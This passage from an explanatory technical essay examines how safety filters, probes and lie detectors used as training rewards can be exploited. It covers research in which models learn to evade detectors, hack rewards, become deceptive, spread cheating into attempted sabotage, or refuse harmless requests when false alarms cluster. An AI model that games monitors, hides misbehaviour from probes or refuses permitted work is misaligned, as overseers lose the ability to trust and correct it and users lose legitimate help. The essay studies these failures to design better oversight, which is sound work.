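where u is a usefulness score from a separate reward model and t is the filter's estimate of the probability that the answer is unsafe. An answer can earn the maximum bonus of 0.5 by being clearly safe or clearly unsafe. In the car example, the step-by-step instructions win. They would lose to the broad overview only if the reward model rated their usefulness below 0.58.

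### What the experiment found

Ball and Haupt trained three Qwen2.5 models and one Gemma 2 model, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. They used GRPO and made one pass through 7,880 prompts: 4,000 jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into a harmful answer), 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 plainly harmful questions. Answers could have at most 96 tokens.

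GPT-4.1 then graded the output of model and filter together, from 1 to 4 for helpfulness and from 0 to 3 for harmfulness. A blocked answer automatically got 1 and 0. Each cell below gives helpfulness first and harmfulness second:

| Training reward | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 7B | Gemma 9B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.13 / 0.27 | 2.72 / 0.19 | 2.63 / 0.07 | 2.77 / 0.14 |
| Usefulness only | 2.38 / 0.15 | 2.76 / 0.03 | 2.65 / 0.11 | 2.79 / 0.05 |
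| Usefulness plus distance from 0.5 | 2.26 / 0.17 | 2.75 / 0.04 | 2.66 / 0.04 | 2.71 / 0.03 |
| Distance only | 1.40 / 0.01 | 2.75 / 0.03 | 2.67 / 0.01 | 2.80 / 0.05 |
| Distance, with the direction set by the request | 1.88 / 0.27 | 2.48 / 0.29 | 2.41 / 0.16 | 2.52 / 0.27 |

Compared with the original models, the full reward lowered harmfulness in all four cases and reduced helpfulness slightly or not at all. But training on usefulness alone did nearly as well, beating the full reward on both measures for the smallest model and matching it for the 7B model. Adding the bonus clearly helped only Gemma. For the 14B model, the bonus reduced helpfulness by 0.08 without significantly improving safety. One possible reason is that the bonus is never more than 0.5 and the researchers did not rescale the usefulness score to match.

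Room for improvement near the threshold was also limited, because between 80% and 93% of the models' answers to jailbreaks already scored below 0.1 or above 0.9 before training. Training raised this share to between 97% and 100%.

The results with the distance-only reward are the best evidence for the method. On the three larger models, this reward did about as well as a strong reward model, or better, and needed only the filter. The smallest model was useless because it refused almost everything, which is a safe way to earn the bonus.

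In the last row, the researchers made the bonus depend on the request. It favoured safer answers when a classifier judged the request harmless, and answers that looked more unsafe when the classifier judged it harmful. The researchers expected the filter to catch those unsafe answers easily. This change made all four models less helpful and three of them more harmful. The number of blocked answers from the 14B model rose from 33 to 305, but harmfulness nearly doubled because the filter did not catch everything. The simpler rewards also favour clearly unsafe answers, so they may fail in the same way.

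Several other results limit how far the method generalises:

- **Filter.** With a 2-billion-parameter filter in place of Llama Guard 2, the distance-only reward cut the 7B model's helpfulness from 2.99 to 2.10. With a 125-million-parameter filter, it fell from 3.02 to 2.71. Harmfulness fell sharply both times but ended higher than with Llama Guard 2.
- **Algorithm.** With PPO in place of GRPO, neither helpfulness nor harmfulness changed significantly.
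- **Judge.** When Gemini 2.5 Flash did the grading, the distance-only reward improved both measures only for the 14B model. The other three became less helpful.
- **Type of prompt.** On plainly harmful questions, the full reward made the three larger models 0.18 to 0.33 points less helpful. This may be what a developer wants, but it means that the overall result depends on the mix of prompts.

Doubling the weight of the bonus changed almost nothing, and adding 1,970 longer prompts to the training data left the pattern much the same. Each result comes from a single training run. There was no run in which the model learned only to avoid the filter, so the experiment doesn't measure the crowding at the threshold that motivates the method.

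### Would the gain survive without the filter?

These tests measure harmfulness only with the filter switched on. A model could produce more dangerous text than before and still get a better grade if the filter blocked that text. Ball and Haupt report how many scores became extreme but not how many ended up at each extreme, so their figures can't show whether the larger models became safer without the filter. An operator who removes the filter, or whose software fails to act on a flag, could deliver the answers that the bonus encouraged.

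The filter's confident mistakes are another danger. If it gives very low scores to one kind of harmful answer, the model gets the full bonus for such answers and they reach the user. The researchers acknowledge this but leave open what happens when a company trains with one filter and deploys another.

The formula also favours one side when the threshold isn't 0.5. With a strict threshold of 0.2, the distance |t − 0.2| is at most 0.2 on the safe side but 0.8 on the unsafe side, so clearly unsafe text could get four times the reward of clearly safe text. The theorem doesn't require this imbalance. A developer could rescale the two sides, or reward distance only on the safe side, and the reward would still discourage scores near the threshold.

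### Rewarding a safe answer directly

OpenAI took a different approach for GPT-5, with a reward that does not depend on the deployed filter. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that multiplies two marks between 0 and 1:

r = h × s.

A model grades safety, s, by comparing the answer with OpenAI's written policy for the topic. A clear or severe violation gets 0, and a borderline one gets an intermediate score. Helpfulness, h, covers both direct answers to the request and indirect help, such as clearly explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives.

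Suppose the four answers in the car example have safety marks of 1, 1, 0.6 and 0, and h is their usefulness. Their rewards are 0.10, 0.70, 0.48 and 0, so the broad overview gets the highest reward. The step-by-step instructions get a reward of 0 because, as with Prasad and colleagues' product reward, usefulness can't make up for a violation.

Before this stage, OpenAI trains the model on examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with alternatives. Older training taught models to either answer or refuse, based largely on the user's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues give the example of two requests for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The earlier model o3 fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the more suspicious one.

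The test compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. A model graded their answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version was safer on "dual-use" requests, which could serve good or bad purposes, and about as safe on others, though it was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal acts. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

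OpenAI also asked outside reviewers to compare the two versions on prompts about illegal behaviour, without showing them its policy. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% for the other version. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. This is useful evidence because the reviewers were not applying the policy that defined the reward.

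The mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But these two models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

The safety grader is still a detector, and reinforcement learning can exploit its mistakes too. But a harmful answer gets no reward for being easy to block, so any real improvement should remain when no filter is running. A company can also change its filter later, because the old filter's score was never part of the model's reward. *ALTSTEER* (2026) places this work in a broader move from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

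### Why a detector goes out of date

Further training can also make the detector less accurate in two ways, and a developer has to check for each separately.

First, training can lower a detector's true positive rate (TPR) by changing what the model writes. Suppose a detector catches 95% of bad answers in a familiar style and 30% of those in an unusual one. If nine in ten bad answers are in the familiar style, its TPR is 88.5%. If training changes the mix so that six in ten are in the unusual style, the TPR falls to 56%, even though the detector is unchanged. This affects both text classifiers and probes.

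The second affects only probes. Retraining changes the weights, so the same text now produces different activations. A linear probe's score changes only when the activations move along the direction of the probe's weights, w. If training moves all the activations by the same amount along w, every score rises or falls equally, so the ranking stays the same but the old threshold is wrong. If training rearranges the activations so that w no longer separates good from bad, the ranking itself gets worse, and changing the threshold can't fix it.

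The standard accuracy measure, AUC, can miss the first problem completely because it depends only on how the probe ranks answers. Suppose harmful answers score +2 on average and harmless ones −2, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe flags scores above 0. It catches 98% of harmful answers. If training then lowers every score by 2.5, the probe catches only 31%, but the AUC stays at 99.8%.

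Tests on real models show something similar, though in the opposite direction. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to recognise harmful requests in four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model: the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model trained on answers written by DeepSeek-R1. On an unseen test set, the probes lost very little of their ability to rank requests, with AUC changing by between −0.015 and +0.053.

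At the original threshold, however, the probes became much more prone to false alarms, which a developer who checked only the AUC would have missed. They flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful on the first models, and 38–68% on the reasoning models.

Tsatsos also measured how far the direction between the average safe and unsafe request had turned in each successor. The angles ranged from 17° to 35° but did not predict the change in accuracy, partly because movement at right angles to w does not affect a probe. Testing a probe on labelled examples is safer than inferring from geometry whether it still works.

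The models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 changed far more than some models trained only with reinforcement learning. In a preliminary check, the activations of the models trained only with reinforcement learning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the original model, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the reasoning models. A similarity of 1 means that the activations point in the same direction. Ordinary reinforcement learning may therefore barely affect a probe. This is reassuring for monitoring, but it is little evidence about a probe used as a reward, because nobody had trained any of these models against the probe, and the probes read only requests.

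A probe can fail even when the model's weights stay the same. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a text-classification probe scored 0.77–0.83 with the prompt used in its training and 0.16–0.73 after the researchers adapted that prompt. Padding of the same length also lowered its scores. The result suggests that operators who change a model's standing instructions should retest its probes, though this probe wasn't a safety detector.

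One way to avoid the activation problem is to have the probe read a frozen copy of the original model, as Prasad and colleagues did to compute their rewards. The same text then always gets the same score. But the copy has to process every answer, which uses much of the computation a probe would otherwise save, and freezing it doesn't solve the problem of new kinds of answers.

### The update cycle

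To keep a detector current, a developer repeats five steps:

1. **Sample from the new model.** The answers should come from the model as it is now, on realistic prompts and with the filter switched off, because the detector also needs examples of what the filter would have blocked.
2. **Label the answers.** This can be the work of people, a stronger model or an outside check such as hidden tests for code. Labelling only flagged answers would reveal false alarms but no missed cases.
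3. **Retrain the detector.** Mixing new examples with old ones keeps it from losing behaviours that the current model rarely shows but a later one might.
4. **Reset the threshold.** The developer can run the new detector on harmless live traffic and choose the score that gives the intended FPR.
5. **Test on held-out cases.** These should include fresh answers and older ones, none of them used in the previous steps.

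The first two steps are hard because bad answers are rare. If 100 exchanges in a million are bad, a random sample of 10,000 contains one on average. Developers therefore have to add prompts that are likely to produce the behaviour, and the sample no longer has the same proportions as live traffic. They can use it to train the detector and measure its TPR, but they still need ordinary traffic to set the threshold.

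Testing a detector also takes many examples. A detector with an FPR of 0.05% will raise about five false alarms on 10,000 harmless answers, though the count could easily be anywhere from one to ten by chance. Measuring the rate to within about 10% takes roughly 200,000 harmless answers.

Before starting the full cycle, the developer can do a quicker check on a probe by running the old labelled texts through the new model and comparing the probe's scores with the previous ones. The labels remain valid because the text hasn't changed. If the scores have changed, resetting the threshold or refitting the probe on the new activations may be enough. But this check can't reveal new kinds of bad answers, because those appear only in fresh samples.

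Regular updating goes back at least to 2022. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic described "iterated online" RLHF, updating both the reward model and the policy about once a week with new human comparisons. The same year, in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues filtered a story-writing model's output with a classifier for violent injuries, and retrained the classifier on examples people had found that fooled it.

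### Frozen, periodic or simultaneous updates

A developer who uses the detector as a reward also has to decide when to update it. The simplest choice is to keep it frozen during training. This requires no new labels, and a given answer gets the same score throughout, so scores are easy to compare. But the detector's mistakes also stay the same for the whole run, so training can teach the model to exploit them.

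*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, compares frozen and updated probes. The researchers started with two open models that complied with harmful requests: Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. They fitted probes on 1,500 labelled answers, half of them harmful. At each of 50 training steps, the model wrote new answers, the probes scored every token, and the researchers adjusted the model's weights to lower the scores.

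Their penalty for a token with probe score z is max(0, 1 + z). The threshold is z = 0, so a token avoids the penalty only if its score is at least one point below the threshold. This safety margin is like the one in Boundary Guidance, but it rewards only movement towards lower scores. The method also puts more direct pressure on a probe than an ordinary reward does, because training backpropagates through the probe to find exactly which changes in activations will lower the score.

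With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 for every model and probe design. The probe scores had fallen for harmful and harmless answers alike. A new probe trained on the finished model could still separate harmful from harmless answers, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, close to the 0.88 to 0.89 for the original models, so the information was still in the model even though the old probe no longer detected it correctly.

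Continuously updated probes reduced harmfulness substantially, and retraining each probe from scratch worked about as well as adjusting the previous one. In a separate experiment on honesty, Qwen3-14B's score on a test of whether it contradicts its own beliefs under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on probe design. General abilities changed little, and new probes worked nearly as well afterwards as before.

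These updates needed no new labels, because after each step the researchers ran the same 1,500 texts through the current model and refitted the probe to the new activations. The probe therefore tracked changes in the activations but never learned from the model's new answers. This may be why the harmless answers were of mixed quality. The models almost never refused openly, and a large share of their responses, particularly Mistral's, was disrupted text, which is harmless but not what a developer wants. In the honesty experiment, the answers stayed coherent.

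Simultaneous training can also update a reward model on the policy's own answers. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematics. In each training step, the policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, and GRPO updates it using the reward model's scores. The reward model then learns from pairs of right and wrong solutions, using the same Bradley-Terry loss as an ordinary reward model.

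The right solution is one that the policy has just written and a simple rule-based checker has accepted. Of the solutions this checker accepts, 96% are correct, which makes them good positive examples. However, it accepts only 63% of correct solutions because it often fails to recognise unusual formats. Another language model produces the wrong solution by rewriting the right one to reach a false answer.

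The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics tests:

| Reward in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The averages come from the individual test results. Hong and colleagues report an average of 38.9% for the frozen reward model with Qwen, which does not match their own five scores. On either figure, training against the frozen model made the policy much worse at mathematics, even as its rewards rose to nearly 1.0. With an updated reward model, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy rose. Reward is therefore a poor measure of progress under either method, and developers need a separate test.

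Updating the detector prevented the collapse, but it relied on nearly certain labels from the rule-based checker, and using that checker directly as the reward was only half a percentage point worse. No such checker exists for flattery or deception. If the labels come from another model, any consistent mistake in them is trained into the detector at every step and then shapes the policy. The models were also very small, and the same balance may not hold for larger ones.

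Periodic retraining falls between the two. The developer trains the policy for a while, stops, collects and labels its new answers, and updates the detector before continuing. The developer has time to check the labels and to test each version of the detector fully before it affects the model. But between updates the policy trains against a frozen detector, so a long interval brings back much of the original risk.

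*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examined repeated cycles of this kind on AlpacaFarm, a controlled benchmark. The policy exploited the reward model's errors less in later cycles, but each new cycle also brought a smaller improvement. Restarting from the original model after each update was reliable but limited how far training could go. Continuing from a later policy often failed to undo the damage from an early, faulty reward model. A better detector therefore may not be enough, and developers need to keep earlier versions of the policy to return to.

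How often to update depends largely on the labels. A probe can be refitted to the current activations after every training step because the old labels can be reused. Updating on new answers can be nearly as frequent if a reliable automatic check can label them. If only people can judge the behaviour, periodic retraining is the realistic choice, with shorter intervals early in training because later cycles may not repair early damage. After either kind of updating, the detector is no longer an independent check, which is one reason to keep another detector out of training.

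Updating the filter can also undo the first approach, because a model trained with Boundary Guidance suits one filter and one threshold. After an update, an answer that was far from the old threshold may be close to the new one, so the developer has to test the model and filter together again and perhaps retrain the model.

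## How do missed cases and false alarms change what the model learns?

Even a freshly updated detector makes mistakes, and in training each mistake gives an answer the wrong reward. A missed case leaves bad behaviour with its full reward, while a false alarm takes reward away from harmless behaviour. What the model learns depends on how often each happens and which answers it affects.

### When misbehaviour still pays

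Suppose bad behaviour earns an extra g from the reward model, perhaps because labellers liked flattery, and each flag costs λ. If a harmless answer earns r before penalties, it earns r − λ × FPR on average after them. A bad answer earns r + g − λ × TPR. The difference between the two is the expected advantage of behaving badly:

g − λ × (TPR − FPR).

Training favours bad behaviour when this number is positive. Here are the results for g = 1, λ = 2 and an FPR of 5%:

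| TPR | Expected advantage of bad behaviour | λ needed to cancel the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.7 | 1.2 |
| 50% | +0.1 | 2.2 |
| 20% | +0.7 | 6.7 |
| 5% | +1.0 | No λ is enough |

A detector that catches half of all bad answers could be useful at run time, but it fails as a penalty in this example because the model still gains slightly by misbehaving. A larger λ would fix this, but it would also increase the penalty for every false alarm.

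Statisticians call TPR − FPR Youden's index, or J. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies its role in training where an automatic checker, such as a set of program tests, gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers who work on such checkers use the opposite labels from those used for detectors, which doesn't change J. Their "false positive" is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, which corresponds to a missed case, and their "false negative" corresponds to a false alarm.

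In their mathematical model of GRPO, the share p of bad answers changes at the rate

−η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, bad answers die out. If J is negative, they take over, and if J is zero, training has no direction. Errors that leave J above zero slow learning without changing the final result. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python tasks with different error rates, accuracy switched from rising to falling at J = 0, as predicted.

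The p² in the formula means that training removes a behaviour more slowly as it becomes rarer, because fewer of the sampled answers show it. False alarms slow this further, so that p eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, instead of 1/t². Halving a rare behaviour's frequency then requires doubling the total training time instead of multiplying it by about 1.4.

This theory covers an easier case than the usual one for a detector. The checker supplies the whole reward, so g is zero and any positive J is enough. A detector used as a penalty has to outweigh a reward model that may favour the bad behaviour, so J must exceed g/λ, which is 0.5 in the example.

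### Random and systematic errors

A detector's errors are random if it is equally likely to miss any bad answer and equally likely to flag any harmless one. They are systematic if either chance depends on something else about the answer, such as its subject or style. The formula for the expected advantage treats all bad answers alike, so an average TPR is a reliable guide only when errors are random.

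Models often tolerate many random errors in their rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. The model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without the errors. But another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J (the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate) was still 0.4. In a further study, random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points. The loss depended strongly on the model, and part of it may have come from the training set-up.

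In programming experiments with J = 0.3, missed cases lowered models' scores somewhat more than false alarms did. Models scored 14.6 when most errors were missed cases, 16.0 when most were false alarms, and 20.8 when there were no errors.

Systematic errors can reverse the result altogether. Suppose the detector with a 90% TPR flags one kind of bad answer only 20% of the time. This kind makes up 5% of all bad answers, and the detector flags about 94% of the rest. The expected advantage of the poorly detected kind is

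1 − 2 × (0.20 − 0.05) = +0.7,

although the average for all bad answers is −0.7. Training suppresses most bad behaviour while encouraging the kind that the detector misses. As that kind becomes more common, the overall TPR falls. Once it makes up slightly more than half of bad answers, the TPR drops below 55% and misbehaviour pays on average too.

A real detector usually gives the same answer the same score every time, so its errors aren't random. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, make this objection to earlier research that reversed rewards at random. The effect on training depends largely on whether the missed answers share a feature that the model can learn to produce.

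In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this with decimal arithmetic, where software can check every answer exactly. They added different kinds of errors to the checker used for training and measured true accuracy separately. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker also accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, nearly all answers earned a reward by about step 50. Accuracy then levelled off, because exact answers earned no more reward than close ones.

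In other runs, the checker accepted any answer whose wording had a particular feature. With one feature, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, and with another it fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the exact checker. The difference depended largely on how common the feature was before training and on what Egashira and colleagues call its conditional advantage, the average true quality of answers with the feature relative to other answers to the same question. A common feature that accompanied poor arithmetic led to collapse, while one that accompanied sound arithmetic only stopped further progress. Rare features that accompanied poor arithmetic faded because the reward for correct answers discouraged them.

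That last result offers less protection with a flattery detector. If the reward model favours flattery, it also rewards the flattery that the detector misses, so a rare, undetected kind may become more common instead of fading.

The checker's error rate before training poorly predicted these outcomes. In one comparison, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both, which halved the range of wrong answers it accepted. It made fewer mistakes before training, but the trained models did worse, especially the larger one. The one-sided error probably pushed them towards consistent overestimates or underestimates.

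However, systematic misses don't always grow. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests with naturally occurring gaps. The share of reward going to wrongly accepted programs did not increase during training. Close to half of this reward went to programs with real bugs, which were concentrated on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a model exploits an error only if it can produce the relevant output often enough for training to reinforce it.

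A developer should measure the detector's true positive rate separately for different kinds of bad answer, including rare ones. An average rate of 90% gives little protection if the detector catches only 20% of one kind that the model can easily produce.

### How far the KL penalty limits the damage

The KL penalty limits how far a kind of behaviour that the detector misses can spread. An example with invented percentages shows how sensitive this limit is to the penalty's weight, β. Suppose 90% of the reference model's outputs are honest, 9% are dishonest and caught, and 1% are dishonest and missed. Honest outputs receive a reward of 1, caught dishonest outputs −1, and missed dishonest outputs 2. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used these reward values in an experiment on lie detection.

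As before, the optimal policy weights each output by its reference probability × e^(reward/β). With β = 1, the weights are 0.90 × e = 2.446 for honest outputs, 0.09 × e^(−1) = 0.033 for caught ones and 0.01 × e² = 0.074 for missed ones. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives the second row of the table.

| | Honest | Dishonest, caught | Dishonest, missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 9% | 1% |
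| β = 1 | 95.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| β = 0.5 | 92.3% | 0.2% | 7.6% |
| β = 0.2 | 37.7% | under 0.1% | 62.3% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.4% | under 0.1% | 99.6% |

With β = 1, training reduces total dishonesty from 10% to about 4%. The detector's flags fall more steeply, from 9% of outputs to 1.3%, so a developer who counted only flags would overestimate the improvement. The TPR on the new model's outputs is only 31%, because most of the remaining dishonesty is the kind the detector misses. With β = 0.2, flags almost disappear while dishonesty rises to 62%.

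Missed outputs become more common than honest ones when β falls below about 0.22. If they had started at one output in a million instead of one in a hundred, the threshold would be about 0.07, so making the behaviour 10,000 times rarer lowers the threshold only by a factor of three. But training can't reinforce missed outputs if the model never writes one during training.

The KL penalty also means that random detector errors leave more bad answers after training. Suppose 10% of the reference model's answers are bad, with g = 1, λ = 2 and β = 0.5. Under a perfect detector, the optimal policy would write bad answers 1.5% of the time. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, it would do so 2.7% of the time, because the errors narrow the average difference in penalty between bad and good answers and so justify a smaller move away from the reference model. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about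 checkers, where final accuracy under a KL penalty depends on J, so longer training may not make up for the errors.

### What false alarms teach

If the detector wrongly flags every harmless answer with the same probability, all of them lose the same amount of reward on average, and the model has no reason to prefer one to another. False alarms change its behaviour when they are concentrated on certain answers. Take a harmless chemistry question and a detector that reacts to technical detail. The numbers are invented, and the last three columns show the average reward after penalties:

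| Answer | Reward before penalties | Share flagged | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 1.5 | 40% | **1.30** | 0.70 | −2.50 |
| Vague overview | 1.1 | 10% | 1.05 | **0.90** | 0.10 |
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.20** |

With a small penalty, the full explanation still gets the highest reward. With a moderate penalty, a vague answer does, and with a large one, a refusal does. All three answers are harmless, so the differences in reward in the table do not reflect safety.

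The same detector does less damage at run time, where 60% of the full explanations would still reach users. With λ = 2, β = 0.05 and equal starting probabilities, the optimal policy trained against it writes the full explanation only about 2% of the time.

Users choose the topic, so a model can't simply avoid harmless topics that resemble dangerous ones, but it can refuse, give a general answer or change the subject. Training is especially likely to favour refusal if the detector almost never flags it and the reward model barely penalises it. Weak penalties for refusal also led Mu and colleagues' human-labelled baseline to refuse every harmless request at first.

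Experiments on arithmetic show how readily a model abandons a style that a checker wrongly penalises. Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected every correct answer in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, but this rate fell quickly as one model learned to answer in Chinese. The model's accuracy recovered, though later than under the exact checker. The usual measure of true accuracy showed little loss, but the switch to Chinese would matter to a user who reads only English.

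If the false alarm rate falls during training, the detector may suit the new model better, or the model may have stopped writing the harmless answers that used to trigger it. Counting flags can't distinguish the two, but a developer can keep a fixed set of harmless prompts close to the forbidden subject and have people or a separate judge rate how useful the answers are.

When a detector flags every possible answer to a prompt, including a refusal, its penalty doesn't affect what GRPO learns from that prompt. Every answer in the group gets the same penalty, so it cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. Only differences in the reward model's scores remain. If a checker supplies the whole reward and rejects everything from one domain, there are no differences left to learn from, and Egashira and colleagues note that training there can do no more than plateau. False alarms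 on only some answers change behaviour more, because the model can avoid the penalty by giving other answers.

A model also learns less when a checker rejects correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based mathematics checker had rejected, 38.5% of which were correct. Fixing such mistakes during training raised a model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

### When a reward model learns the detector's mistakes

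If labellers see a detector's flags, its mistakes can affect the policy through the reward model. Suppose, as in the earlier essay example, that labellers prefer a bad answer to a harmless one 73% of the time when the bad answer is unflagged and 27% of the time when it is flagged. Assume also that the detector flags 90% of bad answers and raises no false alarms.

If the reward model can't distinguish the flagged bad answers from the unflagged ones, it learns from the average preference:

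0.9 × 27% + 0.1 × 73% = 31.5%.

In the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a gap of −0.78 points, so every bad answer is at a disadvantage. A kind of bad answer that the detector often misses benefits only if the reward model learns to recognise it. If the detector flags a kind only 20% of the time, labellers prefer the bad answer 64% of the time, a gap of +0.57 points.

With enough comparisons, a reward model smooths a detector's random errors into an average penalty, but it copies systematic errors if they are common enough in the data and visible in the text. Cundy and Gleave suggest that a detector with a true positive rate of about 90% produced honest models in their experiment because undetected lies were too rare for the reward model to learn that they earned more. When they used a more powerful reward model, the policy generally became more deceptive at the same true positive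 rate.

When the labels contain a detector's systematic mistakes, a more accurate reward model can reproduce those mistakes more closely, even though accuracy is usually an advantage in RLHF. Larger data sets may have the same effect because they make rare misses easier to learn.

Smoothing can also spread false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags many detailed answers about microbiology, the reward model may give lower scores to similar answers that the detector would have passed. The developer can't find this problem by testing the detector alone, so they also have to test the reward model on the same harmless examples.

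### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the detector is wrong, they can adjust the reward to compensate. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, developed such a method before its use with language models. Applied to a detector, it replaces each flag f, which is 1 or 0, with

(f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a flag counts as 1.12 and the absence of a flag as −0.06. Over many answers, these values average 1 for bad answers and 0 for harmless ones, as they would with a perfect detector. The expected advantage of bad behaviour becomes g − λ, or −1 in the running example. For the detector with a TPR of 50%, the same correction changes the expected advantage from +0.1 to −1.

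The correction does this by making each flag count for more. With a TPR of 50%, dividing by 0.45 has the same effect on the comparison between answers as raising λ from 2 to 4.4. This makes the reward for any single answer less reliable. At a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 5%, one flag would count as 19. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, the upper limit on the number of samples needed grows with 1/J². Compared with the limit for perfect rewards, it is about 1.4 times as high for the best of these detectors, 5 times for the middle one and 400 times for the worst.

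The method assumes that every bad answer has the same chance of being missed. For the kind the detector flags only 20% of the time, the corrected penalty averages 0.18 × λ, and the expected advantage falls only from +0.70 to +0.65. The correction is therefore weakest where errors are most dangerous. It also increases the penalties from false alarms concentrated on harmless subjects, just as a larger λ would.

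Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adapted this method to GRPO and added a "forward" correction that requires only the false alarm rate (FPR). An unflagged answer gets a weight equal to the FPR, and a flagged one gets FPR − 1. With an FPR of 5%, the weights are +0.05 and −0.95. These weights average to zero over harmless answers, so the average change to the model comes from bad ones.

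To estimate the false alarm rate during training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. When the mistakes were real ones made by a rule-based mathematics checker, the forward correction raised average accuracy on six tests by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points across four models. It also tolerated wrong estimates of the error rate. The older correction worked less well when the researchers overestimated the error rate, because the number it divides by became too small.

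Both corrections must come after GRPO has rescaled the rewards. If the checker supplies the whole reward, the reward has only two possible values. Any earlier correction just shifts and stretches those values, and GRPO's rescaling cancels it.

The corrections can work despite some systematic false alarms. In one test, the checker wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format. Training without a correction lowered the model's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the corrections raised it to 31–32%.

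Zhu and Kang tested a harder case, in which the wrong reference answers were a model's own mistakes. With half the labels wrong, the forward correction and several other improved algorithms did about as well as ordinary GRPO and remained over 3% below training on clean data. With all the labels wrong, accuracy was 9% lower on the main test. Zhu and Kang attribute the damage to the model reinforcing its existing mistakes. A detector could cause a similar problem if its training examples were labelled by a model much like the policy, because the two models might share blind spots.

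Their work also weakens some earlier claims that training tolerates bad labels. At least 16% of the labels were correct in a data set that previous researchers had treated as entirely wrong. Removing the correct labels made the harm from bad labels clearer.

According to Gupta and Joshi, neither correction has been tested where the policy could learn to exploit missed cases. Occasional use of a trusted check is a more direct remedy. When Egashira and colleagues used their exact checker at every tenth step, training largely recovered from errors that had caused a plateau. Preventing a collapse required the exact checker at every second step. Even then, most models kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded, but combined it with correct work. For behaviour that only people can judge, having them check half of all training steps would remove much of the reason for using a detector.

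### Does rewarded misbehaviour spread?

When a detector misses bad behaviour, training rewards that act, but the model may learn something broader from it. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) provides strong evidence of this. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in other settings, including attempted sabotage. Ordinary safety training with chat prompts improved its behaviour in chats but left problems in agentic tasks. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, the misbehaviour did not spread to other settings in this way, which suggests that the effect depends on how the model interprets the act as well as on the reward.

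Later results are less severe. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied whether character training protects a model when later training rewards misconduct. They taught gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, written rules that included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded it for breaking those rules, either by answering harmful requests written in a certain style or by cheating on coding tasks.

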